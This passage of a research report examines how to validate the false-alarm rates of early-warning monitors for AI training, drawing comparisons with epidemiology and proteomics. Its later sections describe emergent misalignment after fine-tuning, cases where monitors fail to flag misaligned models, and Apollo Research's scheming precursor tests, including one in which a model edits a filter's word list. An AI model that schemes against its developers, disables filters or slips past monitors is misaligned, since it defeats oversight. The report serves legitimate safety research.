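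Whether a large share of false alarms is acceptable depends on how people respond to an alarm. A laboratory might accept half of its alarms being false if each one leads only to an extra day of testing. But people would soon ignore the warnings if half were false and each one halted an expensive training run.

### Comparing rules at the same false-alarm rate

A rule can appear to catch more events only because it raises more alarms. One solution is to compare rules only at settings where their false-alarm rates are about equal. In *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, Mullett (2026) did this for two kinds of feedback-driven failure, one in financial markets and one in a simulated film recommender. Mullett decided in advance to accept a rule only if its false-alarm rate was between 3% and 7%.

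The market data contained 38 negative stretches of trading, so the false-alarm rate could change only in steps of 2.6 percentage points. One false alarm gives 2.6%, two give 5.3% and three give 7.9%. Only a rule with exactly two false alarms could be accepted.

This makes the test very sensitive to luck. If the 38 stretches were independent, a rule with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 5% would have only a 28% chance of giving exactly two false alarms and passing. Two false alarms also wouldn't show that a rule belonged in the band, since its true rate could be as high as 16% at 95% confidence. The stretches are probably not independent, and Mullett set the thresholds on the same data used to test them. Mullett treats the market result only as supporting evidence.

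No rule fell within the band. The closest one that raised any alarms used autocorrelation, and it gave false alarms on 5 of the 38 negatives while catching 1 of the 16 events. Some settings of other rules never raised an alarm. Mullett excluded these as "trivial-silent", because a rule that never raises an alarm can satisfy any upper limit on false alarms. Mullett's own rule also raised no alarms on any of the 38 negatives or 16 events.

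The film recommender provided 4,755 negatives, enough to measure rates in steps of 0.02 percentage points. A rule with a true rate of 5% would almost certainly have landed in the band, but none of the 105 settings of standard rules did. The closest caught 11% of events with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, and Mullett rejected it for giving too few false alarms. Rejecting it makes sense for comparing rules on equal terms, but a forecaster choosing a rule to use might well prefer it to one that caught slightly more events at a 5% false-alarm rate.

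## When does a rate measured on manufactured negatives hold for real runs?

A false-alarm rate measured on manufactured negatives holds for real runs if the warning signal crosses its threshold equally often in manufactured and real negatives. The 8.7% limit for Howe's 33 blocked runs assumes this, because the calculation treats those runs as a random sample of the negatives a forecaster will meet later. Howe designed the runs, however, so real negatives may differ from them in ways that affect the signal. The true rate could then be far above 8.7%, and more blocked runs of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

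### How far apart can the two rates be?

A false-alarm rate measured on manufactured negatives holds for real runs under exchangeability, which conformal p-values also require. For a warning rule, only the signal has to be exchangeable. Suppose a forecaster records the signal's highest value in each negative run, real or manufactured, and shuffles the list. If nobody could tell better than chance which values came from real runs, the measured rate holds for those runs, even if the real networks are a thousand times larger.

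Exact exchangeability is rare, so it helps to know how much harm a small difference can do. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The signal values above the alarm threshold are one such set of outcomes, so

|*f*_real − *f*_made| ≤ *d*

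where *f*_real and *f*_made are the false-alarm rates on real and manufactured negatives, and *d* is the distance between the two distributions of the signal. If a rule raises an alarm on 5% of manufactured negatives and *d* is 0.1, its rate on real negatives is at most 15%. Howe's limit of 8.7% would rise to 18.7%. A distance of 0.1 isn't large. Two bell curves of equal width are that far apart if one is shifted by a quarter of a standard deviation.

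Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a related result for conformal methods, whose guarantees normally require exact exchangeability. On a record of electricity use in Australia, standard conformal intervals should have contained the true value 90% of the time, but fell far short of that over a long stretch. Barber and colleagues limit the size of such failures. In terms of false alarms, their result is

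extra false alarms ≤ (*w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ) / (1 + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

The weight *w*ᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that the forecaster gives the *i*-th negative. The distance *d*ᵢ measures how much swapping that negative with the new run changes the statistics of the whole set of runs.

The weights let a forecaster rely more on the negatives that seem most like the run under observation, but giving the others less weight reduces the effective amount of data. Howe's ten trap runs are too few to use alone. If the forecaster gave them full weight and the 23 bigram runs half weight, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/22.5, or 4.4%, just low enough for a rule with a 5% limit. The forecaster also has to fix the weights without looking at the data. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who uses the method implicitly assumes that the weighted distances are small.

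A bound based on total variation distance can be too loose, because the distance includes differences that barely affect a threshold rule. Suppose the signal is always an even number of hundredths in manufactured runs (0.00, 0.02, …, 0.98) and an odd number in real runs, with every value equally likely. The two distributions never overlap, so *d* is 1 and the bound is useless, but the share of runs above any given threshold differs by at most 2 percentage points. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* is the largest such difference over all thresholds. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses it to derive bounds for conformal prediction that are generally tighter than those based on total variation.

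The forecaster needs to know the distance to get a number from any of these bounds. Estimating the distance requires signal values from real negatives, and a forecaster with enough of those could count the alarms on them instead. Without real negatives, the forecaster needs another reason to believe that the signal behaves similarly in manufactured and real runs.

### An unknown share of traps

Suppose a rule never raises an alarm on simple negatives and always raises one on trap negatives, as Howe's previous-token rule did. If a share *q* of real negatives is trap-like and the rest are simple, the false-alarm rate on real runs is

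*f* = (1 − *q*) × 0 + *q* × 1 = *q*

Testing more simple negatives doesn't help estimate the false-alarm rate on real runs. If 10,000 simple negatives produced no alarms, a forecaster could put the rate on simple negatives below 0.03% with 95% confidence, but the rate on real runs could still be 60%.

Nobody knows *q* for real training runs. Ten of Howe's 33 blocked runs were traps, but Howe chose that proportion. In models trained on ordinary text, *q* could well be high for this rule, because the previous token also helps predict the next one in English.

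In some fields it is easier to estimate what share of real negatives contain a change that could cause a false alarm. Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems*, discusses attempts to detect the brain state that precedes an epileptic seizure. Some methods can't reliably tell that state from the change between sleep and wakefulness, which happens on almost any day without a seizure. A surrogate series made by scrambling the recording wouldn't reproduce a realistic night's sleep, so a method could pass a test against thousands of surrogates and still raise a false alarm when the patient falls asleep. Lehnertz therefore treats success against surrogates as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable detector.

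A forecaster who tests each kind of negative separately can set an upper limit on the false-alarm rate without knowing *q*, because the rate on any mixture can't exceed the rate on the worst kind in it. For Howe's conjunction rule, the ten clean trap runs put that limit at 26%. It applies to any mixture of simple and trap runs like Howe's. The limit fails if real runs include another kind of negative on which the rule does worse.

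### Blocking the signal along with the capability

One such kind could be a run where the capability begins to form and then stalls. Howe's blocked runs are unlikely to include any, because a block that prevents a capability can also prevent its early signs.

This matters most for the conjunction rule, which requires both a previous-token head and an early trace of copying. Copying can hardly begin in a network that has only one layer, or in one where copying doesn't help predict the training text, so the rule has little chance to raise an alarm. This is an inference from how Howe built the rule and the runs, and Howe's paper doesn't test it. If it is right, the 33 runs without an alarm are partly evidence that the blocks worked, and they are weaker evidence than they appear to be that the rule can distinguish a false start from a real one.

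In the extreme case, a rule would raise an alarm only when the copy advantage reaches 2 nats, which is the event itself. Its false-alarm rate on blocked runs would be zero by definition. More generally, blocked runs are a weaker test of signals that are closer to the capability.

The test of the conjunction rule may have been slightly more informative than that. The behavioural signal appeared briefly in two trap-language runs, and if those runs were blocked, a little copying can appear even where induction can't form.

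The first generation of OLMo, a public model, shows what a harder negative might look like. After 8 billion tokens of training, it had a previous-token score of 0.43, more than four times Howe's alarm threshold. Its copy advantage was 0.71 nats, roughly a third of the way to the 2-nat event, so it typically gave the correct token about twice as much probability when it could copy. OLMo had the capability by 12 billion tokens, so it was not a negative run. But if its progress had stopped at 8 billion, both halves of the conjunction might have been present with no event to follow. Howe describes no manufactured negative in that state. Leaving just enough repetition in the training text for weak copying might produce one.

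### Detecting the intervention

A block can also create a signal that real negatives lack. Howe's *label-free* grokking probe, which needed no correct answers, failed for this reason. It had a lead of 34,200 steps but was mostly detecting Howe's interventions.

The probe probably passed its first validation because of how Howe assembled the runs. The interventions changed the time of grokking by a factor of up to about 100, so a signal that only identified the intervention would have given a good deal of information about when grokking would occur. Its lead time could also have been very long, since an intervention can have detectable effects long before the network generalises.

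If a trace of this kind raises the signal, the manufactured negatives produce false alarms that real runs would not, and a forecaster may discard a good rule. If it lowers the signal, the forecaster may accept a bad rule. Xu's comparison of networks with and without weight decay has a similar problem.

One remedy is a sham intervention, which makes the same kind of change to training without blocking the capability. Howe's grouping experiments include something close to one. All the grouped networks had an extra training objective, but none of those with random groups generalised, while most of those with groups based on the correct answer did. If a probe gives the same reading for both sets from early in training, it is probably detecting the extra objective. Comparing either set only with ordinary networks would not show this.

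### Changing the training recipe

Even without a block, a warning rule may depend on details of training that later change. Howe found this in the networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, by fitting several monitors to ordinary runs and then testing them on runs with interventions, some of which held the weight norm fixed.

The monitor that combined several signals had been the best at avoiding false alarms, but it lost its 10,400-step lead on the altered runs. It had avoided false alarms partly by using the weight norm, because ordinary networks generalise only when the norm is in a certain range. The interventions kept the norm outside that range, but the networks still generalised. A monitor that used the norm alone also failed, with a median lead of zero.

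A simpler monitor, which Howe calls a content probe, ignored the norm. It still gave median leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps on the altered runs, but it was more prone to false alarms where blocked runs resembled successful ones. Using the norm had kept the combined monitor from raising false alarms, but it also made that monitor fail when the recipe changed.

Counting false alarms would not have exposed this failure, because a monitor that has stopped responding raises none and its certificate would still look valid. After a change of recipe, a forecaster therefore needs new runs in which the event occurs as well as new negatives.

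Howe recovered most of the lead by combining the content probe with a fixed range for the weight norm. Howe took the limits of the range from earlier papers on how the norm affects grokking and did not fit them to the data. On the same altered runs, this monitor had a median lead of 12,400 steps, or 53% of the delay before generalisation, and missed no events. Howe concludes that knowledge of the mechanism transfers better than fitted thresholds, which had failed to transfer between arithmetic and handwritten digits in either direction.

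The conclusion is plausible, but the test was not very independent. The altered runs came from the same series of papers as the limits, so the range may suit those interventions better than it would a new one.

### The dispute over calibrated P-values

Epidemiologists have argued over a similar question for more than a decade, using far more negative controls. In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) examined how often studies of medical records find drug side effects that don't exist. They re-created three published analyses. One tested whether the tuberculosis drug isoniazid causes liver injury, and the other two used different study designs to test whether the antidepressant sertraline causes bleeding in the upper digestive tract.

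They then ran the same analyses on other drugs for which they had found no evidence of the side effect in product labels, a reference book or the literature. About 5% of these negative controls should have had P < 0.05, but 17 of 34 (50%) did in the liver analysis and 33 of 46 (72%) did in each of the bleeding analyses.

Their remedy is *empirical calibration*. An ordinary test asks whether an estimated effect is unusually far from zero. A calibrated test asks whether it is unusually far from the effects that the same analysis finds for harmless drugs. Schuemie and colleagues fit a bell curve to the bias in the negative controls, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and compute

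*z* = (*y* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *s*²)

where *y* is the logarithm of the new drug's estimated effect and *s* is its standard error. The calibrated P-value is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value at least as far from zero as *z*.

In one of the bleeding analyses, sertraline appeared to multiply the odds of bleeding by 2.2, with an ordinary P-value below 0.001. But *μ* was 0.90, which means a typical harmless drug would appear to multiply the odds by about 2.5 in the same analysis. Sertraline's estimate was slightly lower than that, and its calibrated P-value was 0.71. Isoniazid appeared to multiply the odds of liver injury by 4.0 in an analysis whose average bias was close to zero, and the result remained statistically significant after calibration, with a P-value of 0.01.

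Schuemie and colleagues checked the method by leaving out one negative control at a time and calibrating it against the others. The number of controls with P < 0.05 fell to 2 of 34 in the liver analysis, and to 5 of 46 and 3 of 46 in the bleeding analyses. They expect the method to miss many more side effects as a result.

They also warn that a negative control is useful only if it could have the same kinds of bias as the drug under study. In research on diet, another food would probably make a good control, but the last digit of a person's zip code would not, because it has nothing to do with how people live. Howe's bigram runs have some of the same weakness, since little in them would cause a previous-token head to form.

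Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, object that calibration works only if the bias in the new study and the bias in the controls come from the same bell curve. In their simulations, mild departures from this assumption made the test too cautious, and extreme ones produced too many false positives. Nobody knows how large the departures are in real data. They also found that calibration could make a study much more likely to miss a true effect, and they called its routine use premature.

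New drugs are their main example of how the assumption might fail. Doctors may prescribe a recently approved drug to different patients than an established one, so older drugs may be poor controls for it. In one simulation, harmless control drugs appeared on average to triple the odds of the side effect, while the analysis of the new drug had little bias. Calibration would then subtract a bias that the new drug's analysis didn't have, which could make a harmless drug look protective or hide a real tripling of the odds.

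Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues replied the same year, in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, that this simulation was unrealistic. They argued that no sensible researcher would continue with an analysis that made every harmless drug look so dangerous, and that bias varies much more among real controls. When they compared two painkillers without adjusting for differences between patients, some estimates were biased upward and others downward. After calibration, no estimated ratio between 0.6 and 2.1 could be significant, however large the study. They blamed the unadjusted comparison for this. When they matched similar patients, little bias remained and calibration had little effect.

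They concede that they have no evidence of exchangeability beyond the set of negative controls. Leaving out one control at a time shows only that the controls resemble one another.

Howe's runs illustrate why that concession matters. Suppose a forecaster compares each of the 33 blocked runs with the other 32 and raises an alarm if the conformal p-value of its previous-token score is 0.05 or less. Only the run with the highest score would qualify, so the false-alarm rate would be 1 in 33, or 3%, and the rule would look well calibrated. Now suppose the forecaster has only the 23 bigram runs to compare with the ten trap runs. Every trap run has a higher score than every bigram run, so the rule would raise an alarm on all ten. Leaving out all the trap runs reveals a problem that leaving out one run at a time does not, because each trap run is then still compared with the other nine.

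Later simulations partly support both sides. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* measured how often confidence intervals contained the true effect when an important difference between patients went unrecorded. Without calibration, 31% of the intervals contained it. Calibration with suitable negative controls raised the figure to 79% in one set-up and 91% in another, but unsuitable controls raised it to only 36%. In a test with a different kind of error, calibration lowered the figure from 96% to 87%, even with suitable controls.

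Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, proposes handling a few bad controls by assuming that the controls form two clusters, a large valid one and a small one that may be invalid, and modeling them separately. This makes sense if the small cluster consists of mistakes, such as a supposedly harmless drug that does cause the side effect. But a small cluster can also be the most informative part of the data. Among Howe's runs, for example, the ten trap runs would be the small cluster, and discounting them would hide the rule's main weakness. A researcher can't tell which case applies from the scores alone and has to know how each control came about.

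The disagreement has left epidemiologists with two definitions of a negative control. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) write that the older framework, from Lipsitch and colleagues, requires each control to share the study's sources of bias. The calibration framework doesn't explicitly require this when researchers select controls, and uses many of them to reveal the range of possible bias. Bots and colleagues advise researchers who follow the older framework to decide beforehand how closely a control must match, for instance whether it must share every source of bias or only the main ones.

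Howe's data-ablated and trap runs fit the older framework better. They come in too few kinds to represent the range of real training runs, so their value depends on how well each one reproduces a particular cause of false alarms.

### Decoys and entrapment

Proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, uses one set of negatives to estimate errors and a second set to check the estimate. A mass spectrometer measures fragments of *peptides* (short pieces of protein), and software searches a database for the peptide that best matches each measurement. To estimate how many matches are wrong, the software also searches *decoys*, fake peptides made by shuffling or reversing real ones. If a wrong match is as likely to land on a decoy as on a real peptide, 100 matches to decoys suggest about 100 of the matches to real peptides are also wrong.

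The software uses this estimate to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported matches that are wrong. It corresponds to the share of alarms that are false, not the false-alarm rate.

The equal-chance assumption behind decoys is a form of exchangeability, and it can fail. For example, most tools train a classifier to re-rank the matches, which can make the estimate unreliable. Researchers therefore test the tools with *entrapment*. They add peptides that should not be in the sample, usually from another species, without labeling them for the software. Any match to these peptides is presumably false.

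Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, found that researchers often misread these tests. Let *E* be the number of reported entrapment peptides, *T* the number of reported peptides from the original database, and *r* the size of the entrapment database relative to the original. Two common estimates of the share of false discoveries are

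lower bound = *E* / (*T* + *E*)

upper bound = *E* × (1 + 1/*r*) / (*T* + *E*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool's stated false discovery rate is 1%, the original and entrapment databases are the same size, and the tool reports 9,940 original peptides and 60 entrapment peptides. Counting only the entrapment peptides as wrong gives a lower bound of 0.6%. About as many wrong matches probably landed on the original database, where they can't be identified. Counting those as well gives an upper bound of 1.2%. The stated 1% lies between the two bounds, so the test is inconclusive.

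Of the 17 published entrapment analyses that Wen and colleagues list, only three validly used the method to show that a tool kept its false discovery rate within the claimed limit. A common mistake was to present a lower bound on the rate as proof that the rate was within the limit. Researchers studying early-warning signals would make a similar mistake if they reported the false-alarm rate on simple negatives as the rate for all negatives.

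Wen and colleagues also tested the estimates on a sample made from 18 known proteins. They mixed the peptides of these proteins into a database with 636 times as many castor-bean peptides. Almost any wrong match would then be to a castor-bean peptide, so nearly all the errors could be counted directly. The upper-bound estimate agreed closely with this count.

They then applied entrapment to three popular tools for *data-independent acquisition*, a technique in which the instrument breaks up many peptides at once. None of the three consistently kept the false discovery rate within the stated limit. The tools did worse on whole proteins than on peptides, and particularly badly on data from single cells. Older tools for a different technique generally stayed within the limit.

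Some developers now include entrapment tests when they present new tools. *ProjDIA* describes a test on human cells that uses yeast and *E. coli* peptides as the entrapment set, and reports the raw share of entrapment matches separately from the corrected estimate.

Howe's trap runs tested the previous-token rule in a way similar to entrapment. The conjunction rule hasn't yet had an equivalent test, because Howe specified it with the trap in mind. A fairer test would use negatives that someone else designed without telling Howe how they worked.

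Wen and colleagues also place the burden of proof on a tool's developer, so they tentatively count an inconclusive result against the tool. By that standard, a warning rule with a claimed false-alarm rate of 5% and an upper limit of 8.7% would not yet pass, even if real runs were exchangeable with the blocked ones.

Decoys have one advantage over blocked training runs, which is that the software compares real and fake peptides with the same measurements, so both are subject to the same noise. A blocked run is separate from the run that matters and usually trains a much smaller network. A closer equivalent to a decoy would be a skill that a real run cannot learn, such as translating an invented language that appears nowhere in its training data. Researchers could monitor the run for that skill alongside the real ones, and any alarm for it would be false. But the decoy skill would need a precursor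 that could plausibly form during that run, or its monitor would raise no alarms for the same reason as the previous-token rule in a bigram language.

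## What would it take to certify a warning for a large model?

To certify a warning for a large model, a laboratory would need dozens of comparable runs in which the event does not happen, including some in which the precursor forms anyway. Repeating the initial training of a frontier model that many times would be extremely expensive. Repeated runs are affordable for *fine-tuning*, in which developers train a finished model further on a small set of examples, and the closest test on larger models used fine-tuning.

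### A monitor for fine-tuning

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start recommending dangerous actions to people who never asked about code. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for this change and tests it on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A warning for this change in behaviour can give false alarms in the same way as a warning for a new ability.

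The monitor works as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, they gave each model instructions that expressed a trait, such as harmlessness, and instructions that contradicted it. The difference between the model's average internal activity in the two cases defines a direction for that trait. They did this for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy.
2. Every 10 training steps, they ran the partly fine-tuned model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activity had moved along each direction.
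3. A *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, turned the seven measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%.

The movement in step 2 is

drift along a trait = (*h*_now − *h*_start) · *d*

where *h* is the average activity (a list of several thousand numbers) and *d* is the trait's direction, scaled to length 1.

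The event is the first checkpoint at which more than 6% of the model's answers are misaligned. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the answers to 72 open-ended questions. If all 72 answers are usable, a checkpoint with four misaligned answers (5.6%) is labeled safe and one with five (6.9%) is labeled dangerous, so a single answer can change the label.

Nghiem and colleagues trained the random forest on runs from four datasets and tested it on 36 runs from three others. The monitor flagged 5 of 251 safe checkpoints, a false-positive rate of 2.0%, and missed 4 of 217 dangerous ones. The five false positives fell in four runs, all of which became misaligned within another 20 steps, so counting per run makes them early alarms rather than false ones.

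The other 12 runs stayed benign, and the monitor raised no alarm on any of them. This puts the per-run false-alarm rate below 22% with 95% confidence, but only for runs like these. All 12 used the same dataset of number sequences with negative associations, designed to cause emergent misalignment. It didn't do so here, and it moved the models very little along the seven directions. The monitor therefore had almost nothing to detect, as in Howe's bigram runs, where the previous-token head never formed.

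Nothing blocked the event in these 12 runs either. Nghiem and colleagues had used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they trained all the weights on the same number sequences, one of the four models, LLaMA, gave 9.3% misaligned answers on average, enough to count as dangerous.

The low false-positive rate also depends on the choice of a random forest. With the same seven measurements, a linear model had a false-positive rate of 21.1%, and gradient boosting (another method that combines decision trees) had 11.6%, almost six times the random forest's rate. All three methods had a balanced accuracy of about 71% on the calibration runs, so a laboratory could not easily have predicted these differences from those runs.

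The monitor did poorly as a forecast. Among the 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the event in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4. The median lead time was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a screen that tells developers when to run a full behavioural test. It takes little compute because it needs no generated answers and no judge, so developers can run it at every checkpoint.

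### The same prompts with safe answers

Nghiem and colleagues also built a much better set of negatives. They took a dataset of extreme-sports prompts with answers that endorse reckless behaviour, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They fine-tuned each of the four models three times on the reckless answers and three times on the safe ones, for 24 runs. Each pair of runs used the same 1,000 prompts and training settings.

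In Howe's terms this is data ablation, because the safe answers remove what training needs to produce the event. Unlike Howe's ablated runs, these still showed much of the precursor. Training on safe answers produced 72% as much drift as training on reckless ones in LLaMA, and 65% as much in Qwen. An alarm that measured only the size of the drift could easily have confused the safe runs with the reckless ones. The random forest also uses the drift's direction, and its predicted rate of misalignment for the safe runs was only 21% of the rate for the reckless runs in LLaMA and 39% in Qwen. The actual rate at the end of training was at most 0.5% in the safe runs and between 7.4% and 26.4% in the reckless runs.

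The monitor flagged 2 of 216 safe checkpoints, or 0.9%. The 216 include 60 checkpoints from the reckless runs before they became dangerous, and the paper doesn't say which runs the two false positives came from. The number of benign runs with a false alarm could therefore be 0, 1 or 2 out of 12. The 95% upper limit on the per-run rate is 22% if there were none and 44% if there were two, so even this careful control falls far short of certifying a rate below 5%.

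The choice of method also mattered here. The linear model flagged 53 of the 216 safe checkpoints, including all 45 from Mistral, another of the four models. A laboratory that tested it only on the number sequences might have missed these false alarms, since those runs drift so little.

### Larger models, longer runs and misaligned starting points

The monitor did not transfer reliably to larger models. Nghiem and colleagues fitted it to the four smaller models and applied it to two with 14 billion parameters. On Phi-4, it flagged every dangerous checkpoint, with a false-positive rate of 7.4%. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints but raised no false alarms, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that used only negatives.

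Refitting the monitor to Qwen 14B's own calibration runs cut the misses to 9 of 55, or 16.4%, still with no false positives. That is a large improvement, but it requires the laboratory to fine-tune the new model into misalignment several times before monitoring it. The dangerous examples seem to be essential. When Nghiem and colleagues fitted the smaller models' monitors without any harmful-advice or extreme-sports data, the monitors missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.

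Training all the weights caused a similar problem. Drift levelled off within 10 steps, whereas with LoRA it built up over about 60. At its original threshold, the monitor missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints but gave no false positives.

Longer runs produced the opposite error. Most of the drift in the calibration runs lay along a single axis, and a simple alarm could track movement along that axis alone. During 626 steps of harmless instruction-following, this alarm flagged about 69% of the checkpoints, because harmless training also moves a model far if it lasts long enough. Nghiem and colleagues fixed this by adding a long benign run to the calibration data and accounting for the number of steps. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on risky financial advice. Its false-positive rate was zero on three of the four models and 2.8% on the fourth.

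That result is sensitive to the alarm's threshold. The alarm sounds when its estimated probability of danger exceeds 50%. At 40%, the false-positive rate on Qwen would have been 25%, and at 60%, the alarm would have missed 26% of the dangerous checkpoints on LLaMA.

Recalibration did not fix the monitor for models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning began. The original version never raised an alarm on these models. The recalibrated version flagged every checkpoint, safe or dangerous, when Nghiem and colleagues set both the alarm and the definition of danger anywhere from 5% to 15%. At 22% it did better, missing 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 10% of safe ones, but using a limit that high would mean accepting a model that gives misaligned answers a fifth of the time. The monitor probably failed because it measures change from the start of the run, and these models had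 changed before then.

### Patients at high risk of stroke

Medical researchers can find demanding negatives, rather than manufacture them, by following people who are at high risk but stay well. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke*, trained a neural network on the shape of the pulse recorded by a fingertip oxygen sensor. The network learned to distinguish the last hours before doctors recognised a stroke from earlier hours in the same patient's stay.

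The headline result is an F1 score of 0.94 in intensive care. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of warning periods caught, and a perfect score is 1. The result is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.93 in another of the paper's analyses of the same hospital, where 13,238 of 15,117 stretches of recording came from the warning period. Some patients also appeared in both the training and the test data. When Ding and colleagues kept patients separate, the network discriminated poorly.

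The results for the controls are more informative. These patients were 65 or older, had high blood pressure or diabetes, and were monitored for at least 24 hours with no documented stroke. With a warning period of six hours, the network gave a positive result on 29% of their recordings in intensive care and 14% in an emergency department. When Ding and colleagues then required five positive recordings in a row, the network raised an alert for 40 of 230 intensive-care controls (17%) and 3 of 164 emergency controls (2%).

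The 2% is partly due to shorter monitoring. The emergency controls had about eight usable recordings each, so there were few chances for five positives in a row. Among the 112 stroke patients in the emergency department, 62 had fewer than five recordings, and an alert preceded the recognised stroke in only 41% of the 112. In intensive care, where recordings were longer, an alert preceded it in 97%.

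Even with a false-alarm rate of 17%, about 95% of the alerts would be false if one in 100 such patients had a stroke and the rule caught 97% of them. The false-alarm rate over a whole hospital stay could be higher, because the intensive-care controls contributed only about 13 recordings each.

For AI, the equivalent of a high-risk patient would be an ordinary training run that seemed likely to produce a capability but never did. These runs would not have the artificial traces that blocking a capability can leave. But a laboratory would have to collect them over many projects, and it could rarely be sure that the capability would not have appeared with more training.

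### One run and no blocked copies

Howe lists the lack of negatives among the main obstacles to using the method on frontier models. A frontier laboratory usually trains each of its largest models only once, with no blocked copies. One run without an alarm gives almost no information about the false-alarm rate.

Howe could train many copies because the whole study ran on one consumer graphics card. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 5% takes at least 59 blocked copies. For a frontier model, training that many at full size would cost 59 times as much as the run they were meant to protect.

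Smaller copies would be far cheaper to train. Training cost grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a copy with a tenth of each costs about 1% as much. Fifty-nine copies would cost 59% as much as the real run, and another 59 for trap negatives would bring the total to 118%. But the result would apply to the large model only if the signal behaves similarly at both sizes, and the failure on Qwen 14B shows that it may not, even when the sizes differ by only a factor of two.

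A laboratory might instead start the blocked copies from a late checkpoint of the real run. If each copy repeated only the last tenth of training, 59 of them would still use almost six times as much compute as the whole run. They would also share the first nine-tenths of training, so they would provide much less independent evidence than 59 separate runs.

Accepting a higher false-alarm rate saves more. Showing that the rate is below 20% takes only 14 negatives with no false alarms. If each is a small copy that costs 1% as much as the real run, together they add 14% to its cost. A 20% limit may be good enough if an alarm leads only to an extra test, as Nghiem and colleagues intend for their monitor.

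Fine-tuning avoids most of this expense. Each of Nghiem and colleagues' main runs made two passes through 1,000 examples. A laboratory could repeat the safe-answer control 59 times on the model it wants to monitor, ideally replacing extreme sports with many different subjects. This test would cover misalignment that appears during fine-tuning, but not abilities that form during initial training.

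### Could filtered models serve as blocked runs?

Developers sometimes leave text on dangerous subjects out of a model's training data, which is a form of data ablation. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) describes language models trained on filtered data. A laboratory that already trains such models for safety reasons could also use them as negatives at little extra cost. Howe thinks the necessary training data can in principle be removed at any scale, and that a library of blocked runs is the most useful thing laboratories could take from the study.

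A filtered model may not be a true negative run, because the filter may miss some documents or the model may work out the missing knowledge from related material. The laboratory therefore needs to test the capability directly throughout training. A single test at the end could miss an ability that the model gained and then lost. Howe found that the smallest Pythia model's induction score peaked at 0.93 but had fallen to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

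The laboratory also needs an unfiltered twin that acquires the capability. If neither model acquires it, both may be too small to do so. The pair would then provide no evidence about the filter, and both runs might count as budget-censored.

A thorough filter can make the test too easy. Suppose a laboratory removes all biology from the training text and then tests a warning for dangerous biological skills. The warning will probably not go off, but only because the model knows no biology. A closer equivalent of Howe's trap would keep the ordinary textbooks and remove only the material that makes the knowledge dangerous. The model would still learn general biology, and a warning that measured only that would probably give a false alarm.

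Filtering could also make a model unfamiliar with certain words. A monitor that responded to this unfamiliarity would separate filtered from unfiltered models without measuring how close either was to the capability. To check for this, the laboratory could train a third model on text with an equal amount of harmless material removed.

A few filtered models could show that a warning is bad, as a single trap language did for the previous-token rule, but they could not prove that its false-alarm rate is low.

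### Capabilities with no known precursor

The negatives would be of little use without a warning to test on them. Induction heads have a known precursor because researchers worked out how the circuit operates. Howe acknowledges that most worrying capabilities have no known precursor, and that finding one is a separate research problem.

A laboratory might try to find a precursor by asking what simpler skills a dangerous capability requires. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports on one such attempt. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, was concerned with *scheming*, in which a model deceives or subverts its developers to pursue a conflicting goal. In May 2024 it built tests of two skills that scheming seemed to require, reasoning about oneself and reasoning about what others know. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself, so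 the earlier tests could be checked against them.

In one of the precursor tests, a model had to write an email containing a particular word, while a filter scrambled that word in everything the model wrote. To pass, the model had to notice the filter and edit its list of forbidden words. The model received an explanation of the filter and the location of the list in the easy version, a hint that something was wrong in the medium version, and no help in the hard version.

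Apollo Research ran each test 100 times on each of 22 models. It looked for pairs of thresholds that would have worked as a trigger, meaning that no model below the precursor threshold scored above the scheming threshold. Many pairs missed models that did well on the scheming tests. Pairs with few misses often held almost trivially, because hardly any model could have violated them. The easy precursor tests had some predictive value, but the hard ones had none or were misleading. Apollo Research attributes this to the design of the hard tests, because each usually depended on one unexpected insight and even very capable models could score zero.

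This is weak evidence against precursors in general. Apollo Research describes the analysis as less rigorous than a published paper, and its scheming tests partly measured whether a model was inclined to scheme, not only whether it could. The analysis also compared finished models with one another, whereas Howe followed each model through training. But it shows that a skill can seem necessary for a capability and still make a poor warning, at least when the test for the skill is harder than the capability itself.

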